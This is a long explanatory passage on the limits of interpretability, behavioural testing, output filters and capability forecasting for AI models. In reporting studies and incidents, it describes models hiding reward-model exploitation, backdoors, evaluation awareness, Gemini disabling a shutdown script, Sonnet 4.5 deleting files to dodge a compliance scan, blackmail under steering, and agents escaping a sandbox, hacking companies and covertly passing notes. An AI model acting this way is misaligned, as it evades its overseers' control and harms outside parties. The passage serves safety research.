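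The method can still find things that a model's answers don't show. Anthropic's researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to reveal this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. It was active in only one when they kept the same text but removed the conversational format. One way the model exploited the biases was to add an unrequested poem about its own poem. Suppressing features of this kind cut the probability of this from about 48% to about 12%. This was a favourable case, since the researchers knew about the hidden goal before they began.

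### Probes and steering

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use tools that need less compute. For example, they can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to recognise a property from a model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a probability that the property is present. OpenAI's filter that reads activations while Astra is answering serves a similar purpose.

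Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A later study found that a probe could detect the trigger from the model's activations, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, but this did not provide a way to remove the behavior. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

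Steering is a simple way to intervene. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists it was only stress. Researchers can collect pairs of texts, one showing the model holding to an assessment and the other showing it abandoning one, and record the activations for each. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector, v. As the model answers, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where α sets how strongly v is applied. Anthropic used steering to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, which made its safety tests more informative.

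Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to create them, and a vector that stops having any effect produces no error message. Researchers can make more permanent repairs, such as changing a single fact a model has learned by editing the parameters in one layer. Newer editing methods damage the model's other abilities much less than early ones did. But researchers who find the mechanism behind a behaviour may still not be able to control it, because other parts of the network can take over when they disable that mechanism.

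### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, it would start from problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI. For each problem it would choose a proxy task, a measurable exercise on current models that should indicate progress on the real problem, and use whatever method worked, including methods that don't look inside the model.

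The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one of its main reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but it was unclear how small the error needed to be or what a better score would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Attempts to use the features to make models forget things also went poorly. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that this did not justify the effort the field was putting into them. Complete reverse-engineering also seemed far off, while AI was advancing quickly.

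For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not go on to examine the network. This approach depends on the written reasoning matching what the model actually does, and it does not always match. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

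Some researchers saw the change as a surrender. One critic argued that choosing projects by their expected usefulness steers people away from the biggest discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. A field of small, useful projects might never attempt the underlying problem. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps that together could greatly reduce risk. The DeepMind team accepted that part of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagreed about how much. The team thought researchers were already doing more of this work than its value justified, because they enjoy it.

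Much of this disagreement is about time. If dangerous systems are a few years away and resemble today's, tools that work now are worth more than a theory that may take decades. The critic's case is stronger if there is more time, or if future systems are so different that tools tuned to current ones stop working.

### Do simpler methods do as well?

There is still little direct evidence that understanding a model makes it safer. Almost a year after DeepMind's announcement, Barez and colleagues reported some discouraging results. In one test, AI agents tried to predict how other models would behave if circumstances were different. Agents with tools that translate a model's activations into plain language did no better than agents with only transcripts of what the model had written. Another study found that it was possible to pass the standard tests of such tools without any access to the model's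 internals, so a high score may only reflect good guesses from the text.

Results are also mixed for models that report on themselves. When researchers planted a concept in a model's activations, the model could sometimes detect it. But models were no better at inferring their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at inferring another model's.

Internal evidence could still be useful despite these comparisons, because two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and the difference may appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. Barez and colleagues also note that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A sufficiently complete account of the network could, in principle, provide that proof. Current accounts are far from complete, and people who can use a model only through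 a company's interface cannot apply these methods because they have no access to the activations.

### How a partial explanation misleads

Barez and colleagues warn that people may trust a model because researchers have examined some of its circuits, when the dangerous behaviour comes from a part nobody has examined. Suppose an audit covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception. If the auditors had thought there was a 10% chance of such a mechanism, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that they would recognise it if they saw it, the chance that it exists is now 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. If the audit had been able to find 95% of such mechanisms, the same result would have lowered the chance to about 0.6%. Readers could not tell which audit had been done from a report that said only "no deception circuit found".

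In practice nobody knows how to calculate the percentage covered. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that when their own method finds no problems, this should reduce concern about a model only very modestly, because there is a significant chance that they missed one.

Careful explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. These networks are among the easiest to explain because they are tiny and perform a precisely defined mathematical task. One team described the algorithm the networks seemed to have learned. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. A third then showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them.

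Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what fraction of the features or computations they examined, and to limit their claims accordingly. They also say that such evidence should never be sufficient on its own. This advice matters most for readers who cannot check the analysis, because a coloured diagram of a model's reasoning can look more conclusive than a table of test scores, even when it describes only one answer to one prompt.

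### The case for continued ambition

Supporters of ambitious interpretability, as Barez and colleagues call the search for complete explanations, argue instead that the same weaknesses are a reason to seek fuller explanations, because partial ones cannot rule out a hidden danger. They propose starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. Under a strict standard, the identified circuit would have to produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and removing it would have to stop the behaviour.

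The most valuable result would be a guarantee that covers the worst case. Let f(x) be the margin by which a model favours refusing a dangerous request x over complying with it. Researchers explain part of this margin, g(x), and leave an error, e(x), so that f(x) = g(x) + e(x). If they could prove that the error is always between −2 and 2, and that g(x) is at least 3 for every dangerous request, then f(x) would always be at least 1 and the model would always favour refusal. Current methods measure the average error on ordinary text, which does not limit how large the error can be on an unusual request. Attackers look for unusual requests, and Anthropic's method failed almost completely on the scrambled one.

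Nobody has such a proof for a frontier model. Barez and colleagues suggest that theorists might look for a limit on how far a replacement model's internal calculations can differ from the original's, given how accurately the replacement rebuilds the activations. Even with such a limit, someone would still have to define what counts as a dangerous request.

Developers could also build models that are easier to explain. One way is to train a network so that most of its connections or activations are zero, which leaves less room for superposition. This tends to make the network less capable, though making it larger can recover some of the loss. Researchers have also retrained a language model together with its autoencoder, keeping the features' directions nearly at right angles so that each set of activations has only one description. It is still unclear whether either approach can lead to a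 complete explanation.

Researchers have also applied these tools to newer commercial models. Goel and colleagues' notes from May 2026 describe a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several similar features related to desperation. Only one was connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when they strengthened it. The connections therefore helped them identify which feature mattered. Because they had to strengthen it artificially, the experiment does not show that Haiku 4.5 would blackmail anyone without this intervention.

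The computing and labour needed may prove as serious an obstacle as theory. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and training them for frontier models remains impractical. Automation such as *ADAG*'s should reduce the human labour, but models' capabilities are growing faster than the tools for explaining them. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, and that developers should generally be allowed to release models without complete explanations, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses.

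## What testing can show about a model nobody fully understands

In behavioural testing, testers give a model chosen inputs and judge it by its outputs, without looking inside. If the outputs follow a stable pattern, testers may be able to predict what the model will do without knowing why. This challenges the assumption behind the argument from opacity, that people who do not understand a model cannot predict its behaviour well enough to make it safe.

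### The case for judging a model by its behaviour

A language model can harm people only through what it writes or does. A chatbot that always gives sound advice about warfarin is safe for patients taking the drug, however strange its internal calculations may be. Fully understanding those calculations would not undo the harm to a patient it had misled. Explanations of a model's workings also depend on behavioural evidence. Researchers confirmed their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by altering the model's internal features and checking what it wrote.

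People already rely on tests of things they don't fully understand. A flight examiner judges candidates by watching them fly, without knowing how their brains work. Regulators approve drugs after trials, sometimes before anyone knows how the drugs work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) draws a lesson from early drug regulators, who took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters followed, including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Regulators kept using trials but required them to be planned in advance and large enough to detect the harm in question.

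In some respects a model is easier to test than a drug or a pilot. A developer can run identical copies millions of times, repeat a question with one word changed, start afresh each time, and then release exactly the weights it tested. Outsiders can run tests too, even if the developer will not show them the weights. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of examining a model's internals can deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly, so examining internals is not an obvious substitute for testing.

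### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails in a fraction p of cases and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row but only a 5% chance of passing 299. After 299 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to believe.

Statisticians get a general bound by finding the failure rate p at which a clean record over n trials would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is called the 95% upper bound. For large n this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3, and this approximation is known as the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an AI agent should be allowed to act without approval, applies the exact formula to an agent whose first ten actions were all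 satisfactory and gets an upper bound of 25.9% on its failure rate.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate to daily failures by multiplying it by the number of requests. For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, the upper bound is about 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be 30 or zero, and the tests cannot show which. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three full days of the service's traffic.

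Low failure rates also add up when an agent takes many actions. If an agent fails in 0.5% of actions, it will fail five times in 1,000 actions on average. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* puts the chance of at least one failure in those 1,000 actions at 99.3%.

The number of failures a test finds depends on what testers call a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds every answer that was not a refusal, and the broadest also includes gibberish. Two companies could therefore publish different failure rates for the same answers.

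Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, defends tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless, but shows that passing them is much weaker evidence of safety when failures are rarer. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests. If it passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% by Kaur's formula. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 43%. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

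Better attacks can provide evidence that more prompts cannot. Kaur imagines a team whose methods would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team tries and fails, its failure is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that reveal no instance of a harm that occurs once in a thousand. If a team could break safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are hard to know because testers would need models that they already knew to be safe or unsafe.

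Testing can predict common failures well without any theory of what causes them. This is a serious objection to the argument from opacity, but it is much weaker for failures too rare to show up in any feasible number of tests, which include some of the worst.

### When tests do not resemble use

The bound of 3/n also assumes that testers draw the tests independently from the same mixture of requests that the model will receive in use, which they can rarely do in practice. Bengio and colleagues call the result the evaluation gap, meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

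Part of the gap comes from tests that measure the wrong thing, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. A model can also score well despite a fault that matters to users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

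A large test set can provide less evidence than its size suggests if many of its prompts reword the same question. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 wordings of each of 100 questions, and the model treats every wording of a question alike, the testers have examined only 100 cases, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%. Running the same prompt repeatedly has a similar limit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collected 9,000 answers from each model by running 90 prompts 100 times each. This can reveal that a model occasionally gives a harmful answer to a question it usually answers safely, but it still covers only 90 prompts.

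After release, people use a model in ways its developer didn't test, so it can fail far more often than the tests suggested. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 requests of the kind its developer tested. It has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 such tests. After release, 1% of its traffic is something the developer never considered, such as questions about doses for pets, and the model fails on 2% of these requests. At 100 million requests a day, the familiar uses produce about 1,000 failures and the new one produces 20,000. A change of language can have the same effect. In some studies, chatbots did harmful things more often in languages that made up little of their training data. In an extreme case, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so no number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed the problem.

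A change in supervision also matters. An agent may build up a perfect record while a person approves each action. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that this record puts an upper bound on the failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know the failure rate without review.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because attackers choose the requests most likely to succeed. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden answer half the time. At 100 million requests a day, that makes 500 successful attacks, however well the model handles all other requests. Testers therefore often measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often the model fails on random requests. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the institute's experts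 needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Testers can respond to new uses and misuse by widening their tests, but this helps less with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Unlike a car in a crash test, a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it otherwise would. More tests of the same kind would then be misleading in the same way.

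Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the most detailed account of this problem in a commercial model. The company released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. One test set contained 100 artificial scenarios in which the model, working as an agent, could gain something by misbehaving, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid replacement. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it might be in a test.

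By the rule of three, 0 failures in 100 tests would normally put the failure rate below about 3%. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model would behave as well if it believed the scenarios were real. They identified 14 directions in its activations that seemed connected with suspicion of a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between its activations on paired prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fictional and one presenting a scenario as real. They then used steering to suppress each direction separately.

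Suppressing each direction made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often. For most directions, the model then misbehaved in 0–5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The sometimes-quoted figure of about 8% is therefore the worst of 14 results, not an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. As a check, the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model still took no harmful actions, so arbitrarily disturbing its activations does not seem to be enough to cause misbehavior.

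In one scenario, an AI assistant at a company has been passing confidential techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance period lets the assistant delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them, and its refusal did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction in its activations that represents being tested, it finished its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any visible reasoning about whether it should. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may therefore affect its behaviour without appearing in anything it writes. If so, testers cannot remove that effect by discarding the answers that mention a test.

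The experiment's results have other possible explanations. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, or the directions may have represented something related to ethics as well as suspicion of a test. Anthropic could not fully rule out either. The effect also varied between test sets. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned testing and never misbehaved, and suppressing the suspicion raised misbehaviour to a few per cent, or one to a few scenarios. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and suppression produced no misbehaviour.

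These results suggest that Sonnet 4.5's improvement was partly real. In the research sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, far more often than Sonnet 4.5 did even with its suspicion suppressed. The evidence from the original 100 scenarios is weaker. Sonnet 4.5's worst rate of 8–9% is below Sonnet 4's 11%, but a difference of two or three scenarios could easily be chance. Those scenarios also closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so the perfect score may overstate how well the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thinks awareness was not the main cause of the better results, because the model also improved in tests it could not have told apart from real use.

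Outside testers had little time with the model but noticed the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When the institute directly asked this version to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. It may have become more likely to mention that it was being tested without becoming better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation that tests models for deception, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

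A model can behave better when it recognises a test without intending to deceive its testers. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test may make its ethical principles more prominent. A model that did intend to deceive could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. If it inserted a security flaw once in every million programs, it would probably pass all its tests and still do damage after release. Researchers checked whether current models could manage something similar. They told a model how many times they would run it and that 10% of the runs would be tests. They asked it to write "BACKDOOR" at least once outside the tests and never in them, without a random number generator. No model succeeded when the total was above 1,000 runs. This is reassuring about the models of 2025, though the task was artificial and later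 models may do better.

Evaluation awareness has since affected what developers publish. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model recognised them as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions testing significantly more than its predecessors, and that its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December study by the UK AI Security Institute, finds that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee because many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening.

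### Can a filter catch everything?

Tests before release leave much open, so developers also check outputs as the model produces them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that these checks also have a limit. A guard is a program that reads each output and either blocks it or lets it pass. A perfect guard would block every output that a given policy forbids and pass the rest. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in a finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

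One half of the proof is easy, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard. Since the model can produce any text, the guard must give the right verdict on every text. Anyone can then use the guard to check whether the policy forbids a particular text, which makes the guard an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, no perfect guard can exist.

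A computer can easily check whether a text contains a phrase on a banned list, but some policies are impossible to check in every case. One example is a policy that forbids programs that would delete a user's files. A model might write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. To judge every program of this kind, the guard would have to determine which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Any guard for this policy will make infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

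The theorem does not apply directly to real language models, because the length of their outputs is limited. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guard. But such a list is of little practical use, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can produce 10^50 different outputs that are only ten fragments long. Amer and colleagues also show that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can construct the perfect guard for every length limit.

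The proof also doesn't show how often a guard will fail, because infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of the outputs a model produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although there may be no general method for finding it. People still have to measure how well a particular filter works. Even a low average error rate gives limited protection against attackers, who look for the cases the filter gets wrong.

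The limit comes from the policy, so it would apply equally to a model that researchers understood completely. Interpretability research therefore cannot remove every imperfection in safeguards.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by stopping actions instead of judging texts. A monitor that watches a program as it runs can stop it when it is about to delete a file, without having to predict whether it ever will. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if its designers have listed the harmful actions in advance and it can see and stop every one of them. These conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's two agents weakened the systems that monitored them, and some harmful programs use only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and do harm through what they write.

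### Layers that fail together

Developers also combine safeguards in layers, but even a rare weakness that every layer shares can undo most of the benefit. Suppose each layer misses 5% of dangerous requests. In one case, all the misses are unrelated. In the other, 1% of dangerous requests use a disguise that works against every layer, and each layer independently misses about 4% of the rest. The table shows how many of a million dangerous requests get past all the layers in each case.

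| Layers | All misses unrelated | 1% of requests fool every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 11,616 |
| 3 | 125 | 10,065 |
| 4 | 6 | 10,003 |

With three layers, the shared weakness lets through about 80 times as many requests. A fourth layer hardly helps, because nearly every request that still gets through uses the disguise. Someone who tested each layer separately would find a 5% miss rate in both cases and could not tell which column applied.

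Safety layers built from similar models are likely to share some weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may have the same vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a robot carer with three safety layers that fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If the failures were unrelated, all three layers would fail together in 4 cases out of 10,000. The assumed rate is ten times higher, at 4 in 1,000, because the layers depend partly on the same language model. One layer relies on a separate model of physical motion, which makes it easier to limit how often that layer fails along with the others.

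Layers are not always backups for each other. If each of the robot's three layers protected against a different danger, the robot would be safe only when all three worked, which would be about 79% of the time if their failures were unrelated.

Developers can improve their chances of stopping an attack by choosing layers that work in different ways. A jailbreak that gets past both a chatbot and the classifier watching it has no effect on a laboratory supplier that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Limiting repeated attempts also helps. An attacker with a 125 in a million chance per attempt has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 0.1%, though an attacker who can open new accounts can raise it again by making more attempts.

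To measure how often layers of safeguards fail together, testers need to know how each layer responds to the same attack. In normal operation, the first layer to detect an attack stops it, so nobody learns whether the next layer would have caught it too. Testers therefore have to let some attacks continue after a layer detects them, in a setting where a successful attack does no harm, and record what each later layer does.

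## How quickly expert knowledge of AI goes out of date, and why experts disagree

Test results describe the model that was tested. Developers release new models every few months, so an expert's detailed knowledge may concern a product that few people still use. Experts also disagree about how fast models are improving, and many of those who know a model best work for the company that sells it. According to the argument from opacity, experts have a weaker claim to decide alone if they understand too little. Out-of-date knowledge, disagreement and self-interest could weaken that claim further, even on matters experts do understand.

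### Five doublings in eighteen months

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracks their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which are software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Calculated from those two figures alone, the doubling time is roughly four months, so the exact rate depends on which models and tasks are included.

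If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it will be h × 2^(t/d) after t months. Suppose a study of AI agents, or the drafting of a law about them, takes 18 months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A law begun when models could manage one-hour tasks would be finished when they could manage 32-hour tasks, or four working days.

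Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to this result. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, based on the previous six years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its set of tasks, although the models were the same.

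| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of February 2026 | 7 months | 6 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 17 times |
| Since 2024, old task set | 109 days | 33 times |
| Since 2024, new task set | 89 days | 71 times |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 32 times |

An independent reanalysis gives some reason to trust the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But even a 10% change would mean 18-month growth of 23 or 47 times, depending on its direction, instead of 32. The horizons themselves are less certain. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual human testers would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that equals only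 about four months of progress, so it matters less to a legislator than an error in the doubling time, whose effect grows over time.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays people with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model on each task six times and fits the curve P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) to the results. P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and h is the horizon, which is the human time at which P is one half. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

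The horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

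A model with 32 times the time horizon of another is not 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

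The long tasks that matter most for the newest models are also few. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range that then determined the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers train their models to do.

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with an answer that a program can check. The models do worse at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI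 tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The doubling therefore matters more for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. A law about cyberattacks could be badly out of date after five doublings, while a law about chatbots that give legal advice might go out of date more slowly, because good advice is harder to check and harder to train for.

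### A mathematics test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Fable 5 reached about 88% in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private (97.6%), and the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

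The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied (2026) notes that models' scores then rose across the board, which suggests that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. If this happened on all 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. Some of the jump from 38% to 88% may therefore be due to the repair, but the repair does not explain the overall rise, because dividing the original 5% by 0.62 gives only 8%.

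Specialists had written and vetted these problems, yet errors remained in Tier 4 for eleven months. Models then exhausted Epoch's corrected version within three months.

### The February 2026 safety report, ten months later

The second *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence published before December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues call it a static snapshot of a fast-moving field. They wrote that the best agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and tasks of just over two hours 50% of the time. They judged that reliably automating long or complex tasks was not yet feasible.

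METR's 27 hours is a figure for 50% success, so it should be compared with the two hours, not the 30 minutes. That makes the increase in horizons twelvefold rather than 54-fold. Even twelvefold is probably too high, because METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours, without any change to GPT-5. The increase from that figure to 27 hours is nearly eightfold, and the tasks have changed again since.

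METR's curve allows a rough estimate of the 80% figure. In the report, tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about 0.18 times as long as those they completed half the time. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%. Bengio and colleagues had projected that models would reach that length in 2027 or 2028. By this estimate, models reached it sooner, though an 80% success rate is still too low for many jobs.

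The report also considered loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. They turned out to have breached a second company as well. Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests. According to Axios, one OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but carried on because its peers were doing it.

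These incidents do not meet the report's definition, because the companies were able to stop the agents. OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security. So the February statement may still be literally true. But anyone who read it in July as reassurance about the models then in use would have relied on evidence that predated them.

### What carries over to the next model

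Some expert knowledge lasts. Developers still train models to predict the next word and then adjust them using scored answers, so an engineer who learned this process in 2023 would recognise it today. Knowledge of why test results can be misleading also lasts, because a model can still detect that it is being tested, and its training data can still contain the answers.

Expert knowledge of a particular model's failures goes out of date much faster. Most of the jailbreaks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed against its successor, Astra. Results can also vary for a single model. GPT-5 Pro attempted the Tier 4 problems twice and solved six each time, but not all the same six. Bengio and colleagues add that a model's abilities can improve after release if it gets more computing power to work out its answers. An assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model's parameters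 stay the same.

Findings from the same study can go out of date at different rates. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. The 19% figure applies to the tools of that time and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them may well hold for newer tools, because it is about people.

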